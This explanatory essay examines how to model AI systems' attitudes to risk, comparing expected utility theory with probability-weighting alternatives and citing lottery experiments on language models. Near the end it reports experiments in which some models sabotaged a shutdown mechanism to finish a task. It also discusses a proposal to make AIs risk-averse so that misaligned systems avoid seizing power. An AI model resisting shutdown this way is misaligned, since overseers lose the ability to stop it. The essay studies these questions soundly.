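# Modelling the risk preferences of AI systems beyond expected utility theory

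## Lotteries, utility and what it means to model an AI's attitude to risk

An agent's attitude to risk is how much it will give up for certainty, or for a chance at something better. Economists describe this attitude with formulas that turn a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities into a single score, on the assumption that the agent picks the option with the higher score. The formulas were built to describe people, but researchers now also fit them to AI systems, above all to large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents that carry out tasks for their users. Expected utility theory is the standard formula, but it has serious rivals, and the choice of formula changes what one should expect an AI system to do in situations where nobody has yet observed it.

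### A sure $40 or an even chance of $100

Suppose an agent can choose between $40 for sure and a fair coin toss that pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses. The example comes from *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a paper by Forethought, a research organisation that works on the arrival of advanced AI. In this field, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes, each with a known probability. Both options are lotteries, though the sure $40 has only one outcome, with probability 1.

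The expected value of a lottery is the average of its payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the coin toss, that is 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $0 = $50, compared with $40 for the sure sum. A risk-neutral agent considers only expected value, so it takes the gamble. A risk-averse agent prefers a sure amount to a gamble with the same expected value, and a risk-seeking agent prefers the gamble. Taking the $40 is therefore a sign of risk aversion, since the agent gives up $10 on average to avoid the toss. Taking the gamble is much less informative, because a risk-neutral or risk-seeking agent would do it, and so would a mildly risk-averse agent that would accept no less than $45 in place of the gamble.

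Expected value leaves out most of what people notice about a gamble. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) give three bets that hardly anyone would treat as interchangeable, though each is worth 4.5 on average. The first is a coin toss that wins 10 or loses 1. The second is a coin toss that wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. The third has a one-in-a-million chance of winning about 5.5 million and otherwise loses 1.

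The certainty equivalent, the sure amount that an agent values as much as a given lottery, is a finer measure of risk attitude than a single choice. For the coin toss, it is $50 if the agent is risk-neutral, lower if the agent is risk-averse and higher if the agent is risk-seeking. An experimenter can find it by raising the sure offer step by step until the agent stops gambling. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to language models. Each model chose between an even chance of 20 tokens (an invented currency) or nothing and a sure amount from 5 to 15 tokens, and faced each of the eleven choices 50 times. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about 7.57 tokens, roughly a quarter below the gamble's expected value of 10. Its successor GPT-5.6 switched at 9.49, which fits risk neutrality when the offers rise in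 steps of one token, since the model gambles when offered 9 tokens and takes the sure amount when offered 10.

### Expected utility

Expected utility theory replaces each amount of money with a number for how much the agent values it, its utility, and averages those numbers instead. For a lottery L with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

where u is the agent's utility function. The agent takes the lottery with the highest total. The theory rests on a short list of axioms about consistent preference, and everything distinctive about a particular agent sits in the shape of u.

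An agent choosing between a sure $40 and an even chance of $100 or nothing will gamble if its utility is linear, u(x) = x, because the gamble scores 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50 and the sure sum scores 40. If its utility is instead the square root of the amount, u(x) = √x, the gamble scores 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5, the sure sum scores √40 ≈ 6.32, and the agent takes the $40. The choice changes because the square root flattens as it rises. The first $40 adds 6.32 units of utility and the next $60 adds only 3.68, so at even odds the agent has more to lose than to gain by gambling. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent values equally, is $25, since √25 = 5. Utility curvature describes how fast extra amounts lose or gain value, and in expected utility theory it is the sole source of an agent's attitude to risk. A function that steepens, such as u(x) = x², makes the agent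 risk-seeking, with a score of 5,000 for the gamble and 1,600 for the sure sum.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) analyse the same gamble with a different utility function, u(x) = −e^(−0.01x). This function has constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that the agent's choice between two gambles does not depend on how much it already owns. Its values are all negative, but this does not matter because only the differences between utilities affect a choice. The expected utility of the gamble is −(0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5) ≈ −0.684, which is the utility of a sure $38 or so. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to a sure $37, but prefers a sure $39 to the gamble. It also prefers a 75% chance of $600 to a sure $5, so it does not always prefer certainty.

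The table sets the four functions side by side and adds a second gamble, with the prize a thousand times larger.

| Utility function | Certainty equivalent, even chance of $100 | Choice when the sure sum is $40 | Certainty equivalent, even chance of $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x | $50 | gamble | $50,000 |
| u(x) = √x | $25 | sure sum | $25,000 |
| u(x) = −e^(−0.01x) | about $38 | sure sum | about $69 |
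| u(x) = x² | about $71 | gamble | about $70,700 |

Both cautious agents take the $40, so an observer who saw only that choice could not tell them apart. The square-root agent is the more cautious of the two at that scale, but the order reverses when $100,000 is at stake. The square-root agent would then turn down $24,000 for the toss, while the other would accept $70 in place of it.

Expected utility theory requires risk neutrality about utility, since halving the probability of a payoff and doubling its utility leaves its expected utility unchanged. It does not require risk neutrality about money, as the square-root agent shows. Some writers state that the theory requires risk neutrality. Clatterbuck and colleagues do so in their main text, though their footnotes allow for the exception of money.

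A more serious worry is that putting everything into the utility curve conflates two reasons for avoiding risk. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that a person may prefer a small sure sum to a slim chance of a fortune because she dislikes uncertainty, or because she has no use for a fortune. Economic models often combine the two in one parameter. Clatterbuck and colleagues try to separate them with two diners, Nate and Kate, who both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a dull one that takes bookings. Each has an even chance of getting a table at the fashionable restaurant. By the formula both should try for it, yet Kate books the dull one. A defender of expected utility can fairly answer that Kate also values reliability, so the stated utilities were wrong. But if the theorist may revise the utilities after every awkward choice, the formula fits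 anything, and only successful predictions of new choices can show that the revised utilities mean something.

### Stochastic dominance

Choosing a lottery when a dominating one is available is a mistake on any attitude to risk. One lottery has first-order stochastic dominance over another if, for every amount, it gives at least as good a chance of winning that much or more, and for some amount it gives a better chance. An even chance of $100 or $10 dominates an even chance of $100 or nothing, and so does a 51% chance of $100. Dominance is sometimes harder to spot. A lottery with a 30% chance of $120, a 25% chance of $100 and a 45% chance of nothing also dominates the even chance of $100 or nothing, because it offers a 55% chance of at least $100, rather than 50%, and some chance of more.

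The choice between the sure $40 and the coin toss can reveal an attitude to risk because neither option dominates the other. The sure $40 gives a better chance of reaching any amount up to $40, and the toss gives a better chance of reaching any larger amount up to $100.

Any utility function that rises with money respects dominance, whatever its curvature. If an agent cares only about the money and still picks a dominated lottery, it has misread the question, answered at random, or used a defective choice rule. Mikaelson and colleagues found a related problem in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In some conditions, its preference for the sure option did not rise steadily as the sure amount rose, so they could not estimate a valid certainty equivalent from those answers. Dominance is also a check on formulas, because a formula that predicts dominated choices needs evidence that agents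 make them.

### Three questions about an AI's attitude to risk

Calling an AI system "risk-averse" can be a claim about its preferences, about the formula that best predicts its choices, or about the attitude its designers should want it to have. Each claim requires different evidence, and establishing one does not necessarily establish another.

The hardest question is what preferences a system has, because a language model's choice may reflect its own attitude, a guess about its user's attitude, or a habit of treating such questions as arithmetic. In the token experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 switched at 9.10 tokens when the tokens were its own, at 7.98 when it chose for a human, and at 9.48 when it chose for another AI. So at least part of its caution depends on whom it is choosing for.

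In *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) conclude that most of the models they tested have stable dispositions towards risk, comparable to personality traits. They gave six language models and 100 people three tasks: steering a drone, sorting patients by urgency and allocating investments. In each task, participants first rated the danger and then chose how boldly to act. Five of the six models ranked in nearly the same order, from most to least cautious, across the tasks. The sixth, xAI's Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious in the other two tasks.

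Mikaelson and colleagues suggest a plainer explanation for steadiness in their lottery tasks: newer models calculate the expected value and act on it, and the wording of the question doesn't change the result. They found that older OpenAI models came closer to risk neutrality when the calculation was made easier, either by showing all the offers together or by giving the models room to reason before answering. This is good evidence about simple lotteries, but the explanation doesn't cover the drone and hospital cases, where the models had no stated odds to multiply. It also doesn't account for all of their own results, since GPT-5.6 Sol was close to risk neutral with tokens and small dollar sums but became cautious as the dollar amounts grew.

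Predicting a system's choices is a more modest aim than explaining how it makes them. A square-root utility function may predict those choices very well even if nothing inside the system computes a square root. The system's written reasoning is weak evidence about which formula to use, because its stated explanation may not be what produced its answer. The test of a formula is whether it predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

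A formula that predicts choices well does not settle what attitude to risk designers should want an AI system to have, which is a question of value. Clatterbuck and colleagues separate the two issues by asking both how accurately a theory of risk describes real agents and how rational its recommended decisions are. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, argues that there is no "right" attitude, so an AI system that gives advice should match the attitude of the person who has to decide. She describes a patient whose biopsy was negative but whose scan was still slightly unclear. An AI system recommended a surgical test, but the patient, who was less risk-averse than the system, declined it and is free of cancer 25 years later. The case shows how a system can build in an attitude that the person taking its advice never chose. However,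 the patient also knew more than the system did about her own health and family history, so she may have disagreed with it about the probabilities as much as about risk, and the good result does not prove that her gamble was wise.

Clatterbuck and colleagues give developers a larger role. If an AI agent is a proxy for its user, it should copy the user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant would. If it is closer to an off-the-shelf tool, its developers should set that attitude or keep it within narrow limits.

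### Why the choice of formula matters for AI

People usually try an AI system on small decisions before trusting it with large ones. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether a model's choices in small gambles are a guide to its choices in large ones. Each gamble had an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. The certainty equivalents of Claude Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash were about 5% below the expected value at the bottom of that range and roughly 15% below it at the top. Someone who fitted a formula to the small gambles would therefore need the right formula, as well as good data, to predict the models' choices in the large ones.

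Some safety proposals rely on the same kind of extrapolation. Forethought recommends training AI systems to be risk-averse, so that a system with bad goals would choose a small, reliable payment over a risky attempt to seize power. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor et al., 2026) begins to test how well such training generalizes from small stakes to enormous ones.

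A smoothly bending curve may also be the wrong kind of formula. In one of Mikaelson and colleagues' scenarios, Claude Opus 5 played the manager of a teachers' pension fund and chose a sure return of 6% a year over an even chance of 12% or 2%. It acknowledged that the gamble had the higher average, but its reasoning, taken at face value, was about meeting a target. It wrote that the fund's proper objective was "maximizing the probability of meeting those obligations".

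There are four competing accounts of choices like these. In expected utility theory, caution comes entirely from the curvature of the utility function. Probability-weighting theories, chiefly rank-dependent utility and cumulative prospect theory, can give a lottery's worst or best outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would. In target-based theories, the agent has a target amount and prefers the lottery most likely to reach it. SP/A theory, developed by the psychologist Lola Lopes, combines a weighting of the worst outcomes (security) or the best (potential) with the chance of reaching an aspiration level, the amount below which the agent counts a result as failure.

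## The case for expected utility

Expected utility is older than the arguments that now support it. In *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory*, Fishburn (1988) traces the idea to the St. Petersburg game, a puzzle from 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each possible length of the game adds $1 to the expected value, so the expected value is infinite, yet most people would sell their place for a small sum. In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested that people value money by its square root, which makes a place worth a little under $6. Ten years later Daniel Bernoulli proposed a logarithm instead.

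Both men assumed that a sensible person averages utilities. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead set out a few conditions on how an agent ranks lotteries, and proved that any agent that meets them chooses as if it were averaging utilities. Anyone who rejects expected utility therefore has to name a condition that a reasonable agent may break.

### The axioms and the theorem

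The axioms concern mixtures, which are lotteries whose prizes may themselves be lotteries. A mixture of A and C yields A with some probability p and C otherwise. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, gives four axioms, which apply to any lotteries A, B and C:

1. Completeness: the agent prefers A to B, prefers B to A, or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
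3. Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it prefers some mixture of A and C to B, and it prefers B to some other mixture of A and C.
4. Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it prefers a mixture of A and C to a mixture of B and C in the same proportions, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.

Continuity rules out prizes that are infinitely better or worse than others. An agent that prefers $100 to $40 and $40 to nothing must trade the $40 for a gamble between $100 and nothing if the chance of winning is high enough, and keep the $40 if the chance is low enough. Fishburn describes this axiom as more a mathematical requirement for using real numbers than a requirement of rationality, because without it there may be no way to assign each lottery a single number that preserves the agent's ranking.

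The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The function is unique up to scale and origin, meaning that if u represents the agent's preferences, so does any function au + b with a greater than zero, and no other function does. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in their zero point and the size of a degree. An agent with utility √x makes the same choices as one with utility 2√x + 3, but not as one with utility x, even though all three rank sums of money in the same order. *On expected utility, part 2* makes the point that the ratio between gaps in utility is what matters. For the square-root agent, the step from nothing to $40 is worth about 1.7 times the step from $40 to $100 on any permitted scale.

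These utilities represent a person's preferences between gambles, rather than the amount of satisfaction she gets from each outcome. Fishburn contrasts two ways of finding the sum whose utility lies halfway between those of $0 and $100. On Bernoulli's approach, it is the sum at which her preference for $100 over that sum is as strong as her preference for that sum over nothing. On von Neumann and Morgenstern's approach, the only one of the two that the theorem concerns, it is the sum at which she is indifferent between taking that sum and tossing a coin for $100 or nothing. She could consistently answer $40 on the first approach and $25 on the second.

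### Why independence makes value linear in probability

Most of the proof relies on independence. Fishburn's version starts with a very good lottery and a very bad one, such as a sure $100 and a sure $0. By continuity, the agent values any lottery ranked between these two as much as some mixture of them. The lottery's utility is defined as the chance of the $100 in that mixture. For the square-root agent, a sure $25 has utility 0.5, because the agent values it as much as an even chance of $100.

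Now take a lottery that pays $25 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Independence lets the agent replace the $25 with its equivalent, an even chance of $100, without changing the value of the whole. The result is a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of $100, so the utility of the lottery is 0.2. The same substitution works for every mixture and gives

u(pA + (1 − p)C) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(C).

Under expected utility theory, an extra percentage point of probability has the same value whatever the starting probability. Raising the chance of a prize from 0% to 1% is worth as much as raising it from 50% to 51%, or from 99% to 100%. Without the independence axiom, replacing an outcome with an equally good lottery could change the value of the whole lottery, and the expected utility formula would not follow.

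### Measuring curvature

Since probabilities enter the formula in a fixed way, two agents that satisfy the axioms and rank sums of money alike can differ in their attitude to risk only through the curvature of u. Economists measure that curvature with two quantities, usually named after Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt. Absolute risk aversion is

A(x) = −u″(x) / u′(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function at wealth x and u″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Dividing one by the other cancels the arbitrary scale of u. Relative risk aversion multiplies the result by wealth, R(x) = x × A(x).

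A gamble's risk premium is its expected value minus its certainty equivalent. For small gambles, the premium is roughly half the agent's absolute risk aversion, A(x), times the variance of the payoff. The table gives the premium for an even chance of winning or losing $10, which has a variance of 100. A negative premium means that the agent would pay to gamble.

| Utility function | Absolute risk aversion | Relative risk aversion | Premium at wealth of $50 | Premium at wealth of $5,000 |
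|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | none | none |
| √x | 1/(2x) | 0.5 | about 50 cents | about half a cent |
| log x | 1/x | 1 | about $1 | about 1 cent |
| −e^(−0.01x) | 0.01 | 0.01x | about 50 cents | about 50 cents |
| x² | −1/x | −1 | about −$1 | about −1 cent |

Relative risk aversion matters when the stakes grow. If it is constant, as with a square-root utility function, multiplying every payoff by a thousand multiplies the certainty equivalent by a thousand. If absolute risk aversion is constant instead, the agent becomes extremely cautious about large sums.

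In the large-stakes gambles of Mikaelson and colleagues, two models' discount on expected value grew from about 5% at $10 to roughly 15% at $10 million. Neither of the usual one-parameter utility functions fits this increase. With constant relative risk aversion over the payoffs, the discount would have stayed at 5%. With constant absolute risk aversion fitted to the $10 gamble, it would have risen to nearly 50%, because the agent would have valued the $10 million gamble at barely more than its worst outcome. These results do not refute expected utility, because some other utility function can fit both figures.

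### A common pattern that breaks independence

Many people violate independence, even though it looks harmless when stated in the abstract. The best-known demonstrations are based on choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published a simple version in 1979, and *Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) reports the results. In one choice, 80% of 95 participants preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. In the other, 65% of 95 participants preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

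No utility function allows both majority choices. Set the utility of nothing at zero. Preferring the sure sum means that

u(3,000) > 0.8 × u(4,000).

Preferring the 20% chance of $4,000 means that 0.2 × u(4,000) > 0.25 × u(3,000), and dividing both sides by 0.25 gives

0.8 × u(4,000) > u(3,000),

which contradicts the first inequality.

This pattern conflicts with independence because each of the smaller chances is a 25% chance of getting one of the original options and a 75% chance of getting nothing. For the 25% chance of $3,000, that option is the sure $3,000. For the 20% chance of $4,000, it is the lottery that pays $4,000 with probability 80%. Under independence, mixing both options with the same 75% chance of nothing cannot change which one the agent prefers.

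If the same people answered both questions, at least 45% of them must have made the pair of choices that expected utility theory rules out, since 80% and 65% add up to 145%. Careless answering is a poor explanation, because purely random errors would pull the choices towards an even split but would not turn a large majority for the smaller prize into a clear majority for the larger one.

### The argument from choices in sequence

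A defender of expected utility can accept that these results describe how people choose and still argue that those choices were mistakes. The strongest argument for that view replaces a single choice with a sequence of choices made over time. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory* is one of several works that defend independence in this way.

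Suppose a game begins with a draw that ends it 75% of the time, leaving the player with nothing. If the game continues, the player chooses between $3,000 for sure and an 80% chance of $4,000. Before the draw, a plan to take the sure sum amounts to a 25% chance of $3,000, and a plan to gamble amounts to a 20% chance of $4,000. An agent with the common pattern of preferences therefore plans to gamble. If the game continues, however, the agent prefers the sure $3,000 to the 80% chance of $4,000, so it abandons its plan. It has learned only that the game did not end, which the plan already allowed for.

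A trader can profit from this change of mind. Suppose the agent starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if the game survives the draw. Before the draw, the agent pays $1 to exchange it for a ticket that gives an 80% chance of $4,000 if the game survives. If the game ends, the agent has lost $1. If the game survives, the agent pays another $1 to change back and ends with $2,998, instead of the $3,000 it would have had by refusing both trades. The agent is worse off either way, so this is a money pump, a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one and that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.

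An expected utility maximiser cannot fall into this trap. The draw multiplies the expected utility of both plans by 0.25, so the agent prefers the same option before and after the draw.

*On expected utility, part 2* uses the same reasoning to defend long shots. Suppose someone is always indifferent between saving a number of lives for certain and a coin toss that saves twice as many or none. After seven such tosses in a row, this person is indifferent between saving one life for certain and a chance of about 0.8% of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 people offers a higher probability of saving more lives, so this person must prefer it to saving one person for certain. But if there is always a prize large enough to justify another toss, the same steps justify giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of something vast. The essay treats this consequence as a red flag and a reason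 to take an interest in utility functions with an upper limit.

### Foresight, resolve and missing preferences

An agent that thinks ahead will not pay the two dollars. It knows that it will choose the sure $3,000 if the game continues, so it sees the first exchange as paying $1 for nothing and declines. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises this objection to money pumps in general, because the victim makes each choice without considering later ones.

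Foresight does not remove the conflict, though. The agent still prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000, and it can get its preferred gamble only if someone removes its later option. It might pay $5 for this, which would leave it $5 poorer, whatever happened, than an agent that followed the same plan unaided. The agent has correctly predicted how it will behave, and if it cannot change that behaviour, $5 may be a fair price for preventing it, although critics consider the payment wasteful.

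Foresight gives even less protection to an agent with cyclic preferences, which prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Targets that shift with the options on offer can produce such cycles. The agent can try to avoid a money pump by backward induction, working out what it will do at its last choice and reasoning back to its first. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) describes a pump that exploits cyclic preferences even when the agent reasons this way. Unlike earlier pumps of this kind, it does not require the agent to keep trusting its own rationality after making an irrational move. The result supports transitivity but does not strengthen the argument for independence.

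Another way out is to make a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. A resolute agent plans to gamble, survives the draw and gambles. It pays no one and gets the 20% chance of $4,000 that it wanted. The obvious objection is that, after the draw, the agent turns down a sure $3,000 that it would have accepted without the plan. Gustafsson (2022) argues against resolute choice in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he also finds compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. Still, keeping to a plan is not obviously a defect, and it avoids the loss. It also makes agents harder to predict, because two agents with the same options may choose differently if only one of them has a plan, and an observer who records only the options will miss that difference.

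An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has no preference between a laptop and a holiday, and still has none when $10 comes with the laptop. If it were indifferent between the laptop and the holiday, it would prefer the laptop with $10 to the holiday. Such an agent might exchange the laptop and the $10 for the holiday, and later exchange the holiday for the laptop alone, losing $10 without ever acting against a preference. It can protect itself by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has argued that there is no successful money pump against incomplete preferences in AI systems. Bales suspects that there is one, but leaves the question open.

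An agent can break independence and still avoid a sure loss if it sticks to its plans. The sequential argument shows that an agent that breaks independence must give up money, the freedom to reconsider, or opportunities to commit. Whether that is too much to give up depends on the agent's circumstances.

### Will advanced AI systems maximise expected utility?

Some writers have used money pumps to predict what AI systems will be like. Bales reconstructs one such argument, inspired by the AI researchers Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Its premises are that developers will put great effort into making advanced systems competent, and that an exploitable system is less competent than it could be. Its conclusion is that advanced systems will avoid exploitation, satisfy the axioms and behave as expected utility maximisers.

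Bales argues that this fails at every step. First, nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The closest example is an agent that will pay a penny to eliminate the risk of some terrible outcome, whether that risk is 10%, 1% or one in a billion. The agent may look foolish, but it has not accepted a guaranteed loss. Gustafsson agrees that the case for continuity is only almost a money pump. It is also unclear whether a capable system would avoid this behaviour. Bales imagines one that promotes wellbeing and treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad. It would pay a fixed amount to avoid even the slightest chance of that outcome.

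Bales also doubts that competitive pressure removes exploitable preferences. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. If three directors rank projects in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Bales offers such cases only as suggestive evidence, and a board may be a poor guide to a single AI system because its members have different aims.

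His argument about whether satisfying the axioms is worth the effort is stronger. Immunity to money pumps helps only if someone knows about the flawed preferences, wants to exploit them and has the means to offer the trades. Even then, that person can usually use lies, threats or better information instead, and satisfying the axioms protects against none of these. Making preferences consistent also takes effort that could go into other abilities, such as understanding financial markets. No real system can perform enough computation to maximise expected utility exactly over a detailed description of the world.

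Intransitive preferences cause a further problem when an AI system helps to train its successor. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences, and might, for example, pay to get A instead of C. Because the original system prefers C to A, it would regard this as paying for something worse. It therefore has a reason not to make its successor's preferences transitive.

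Even if the prediction were true, it might not rule out any behaviour. An agent that pays a penny to exchange an apple for a banana, another to exchange the banana for a carrot and a third to get the apple back seems to have cyclic preferences. But an observer can say that it values a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case it is maximising expected utility. As in the restaurant case of Clatterbuck and colleagues, any behaviour fits the theory unless something restricts the utility function in advance.

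Defenders of expected utility can make the weaker claim that pressure to be competent may push AI systems towards maximising expected utility without taking them all the way. The push should be greatest in the situations that systems meet most often or in which others are most likely to exploit them. Defenders can also keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, or use a theory that does without it. To predict anything, they then need independent evidence about a system's goals, perhaps from how developers train it or from a general tendency towards simple goals. Bales considers all of these reasonable, and recommends using expected utility as one model among several.

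Evidence from recent language models gives the defenders limited support. The shift towards risk neutrality between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.6 fits the prediction, since risk neutrality is one form of expected utility maximisation. But if the newer model is only calculating expected values, as Mikaelson and colleagues suggest, it need not have consistent preferences elsewhere.

### Might a safe assistant need to break the axioms?

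In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that safe AI assistants need to break two of the axioms, completeness and continuity. Others in the debate so far assume that breaking the axioms is a weakness. Benavoli et al. analyse a game in which a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it must learn from her choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing or defer to her.

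If a human sometimes errs, a robot that is certain of her preferences never gains by deferring to her, because it expects her only to add mistakes. A robot that is uncertain may defer, because she might correct its mistakes. In 1,000 simulated games, a robot that learned from 30 error-prone human choices per game but kept only its single best estimate of her preferences never deferred.

Developers often assume completeness when they collect preference data. They commonly show people two answers from a language model and ask which is better, with no option to say that the two are incomparable. Suppose a person cares about both honesty and kindness, and one answer is more honest while the other is kinder. If she has to choose, she may weigh the two values differently from one day to the next. Benavoli and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of such shifting weights, a perfectly rational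 person looks to a robot like one who makes errors. A robot that is certain of her preferences will then never defer to her. They propose letting her say that the answers are incomparable, and having the robot represent her preferences with several utility functions that it does not force into a single ranking.

This is a good argument for recording incomparability, but a weaker one for the claim that an assistant must have incomplete preferences to be safe. In the forced-choice case, the robot's certainty stops it from deferring. A robot with a single utility function and suitable uncertainty may still defer.

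Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity so that a robot will reliably obey shutdown instructions. They cite experiments in which language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. A designer might give the robot a bonus of 100 units of utility for obeying a shutdown instruction. If each task is worth 30 units, the robot will shut down rather than finish three tasks, but it will disobey in order to finish four. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks for which the robot will disobey, and an infinite bonus makes all obedient actions equally good, so the robot can no longer choose sensibly among them. Benavoli and colleagues therefore use a lexicographic utility, under which the robot first compares its options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the value of its tasks only to break ties. These preferences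 are non-Archimedean, meaning that one consideration outweighs any finite amount of another. They violate continuity but can still satisfy independence.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with an absolute rule against killing could never drive a car, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They consider shutdown easier because the instruction is clear and engineers can prepare for its effects. But a robot can rarely be certain that its actions will leave the shutdown mechanism working. If it ranks obedience above everything else, it should give up any amount of useful work to reduce the chance of a failure by one in a billion. This is the behaviour that the near-money pump for continuity exposes.

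A large finite bonus avoids this if the total value of the robot's tasks has an upper limit. If that limit is 10 units and the bonus is 1,000, the robot will never disobey a shutdown instruction outright. It will accept at most a 1% risk of failing to obey, and it will accept that much only when all 10 units are at stake. Such a robot satisfies all four axioms, and its designers can lower the risk it will accept by raising the bonus.

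## The case for weighting probabilities

Lara Buchak's *Risk and Tradeoffs* describes two people who both prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be certain of $50 than risk leaving with nothing. Expected utility theory has to explain both preferences by assuming that the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true of Alice but not of Bob.

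On the rival view, Alice is cautious about outcomes and Bob is cautious about chances, so describing their attitudes requires a weighting function for probabilities as well as a utility function. Wakker (1994), in *Separating Marginal Utility and Probabilistic Risk Aversion*, gives a further reason for keeping the two apart: economists also use utility where nobody is gambling, for instance to decide how steeply income tax should rise. If Bob's utility curve includes his dislike of gambling, it no longer shows how much good an extra dollar does him.

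A flattening curve predicts this choice of Bob's correctly, and a defender of expected utility can reply that only his choices matter. But the same curve also commits him to other choices. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about an agent whose utility function never steepens and who, however rich she is, turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. She must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. To refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, she must value an extra dollar at least 9% less each time her wealth grows by $210. Once she is $21,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth less than a ten-thousandth of what it was, so no prize can make up for the loss of $1,000.

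Few people would refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, but Rabin's result still holds if an agent refuses it only below a certain level. If an agent turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 whenever her lifetime wealth is below $350,000, then at $340,000 she must turn down an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670.

### The Allais choices

Rabin's argument relies on many choices at many levels of wealth, but Maurice Allais's relies on only two choices. The first is between $1 million for sure and a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people take the sure million. The second is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Most people choose the chance of $5 million.

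In each choice, the agent decides whether to exchange an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. The remaining 89% chance yields the same outcome under both options, which is $1 million in the choice with the sure sum and nothing in the choice between long shots. Under the independence axiom, this shared 89% cannot affect the preference. If the utility of nothing is zero, taking the sure $1 million implies that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and preferring the long shot at $5 million implies the reverse.

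People with professional experience of risk choose in the same way. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave 156 money managers a version in which the payoffs depended on how the Dow Jones index moved by the next day. In the first problem, 68% preferred a sure $25,000 to a bet that would pay $75,000 after a large rise, nothing after a rise within a narrow band just below that, and $25,000 otherwise. In the second, both options paid nothing in that last case, and 77% chose the bet on $75,000. 53% of the managers violated independence by choosing the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the bet in the second.

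### Building value up from the worst outcome

Rank-dependent utility, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, allows these choices by changing one step in the expected utility formula. The step is easiest to see after regrouping the formula's terms, which leaves its value unchanged. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes a man choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a risky start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.29 × 6 + 0.01 × 7 = 4.01, so by that standard he should slightly prefer the start-up.

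The same total comes from starting at the worst outcome and adding each possible gain. He is certain of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of getting at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least a further 2, and a 1% chance of 1 more on top:

1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

The figures 0.8, 0.3 and 0.01 are decumulative probabilities, the chances of getting a given amount or more. Rank-dependent utility passes each of them through a weighting function w before multiplying. For outcomes ordered from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with Pᵢ as the chance of getting xᵢ or more,

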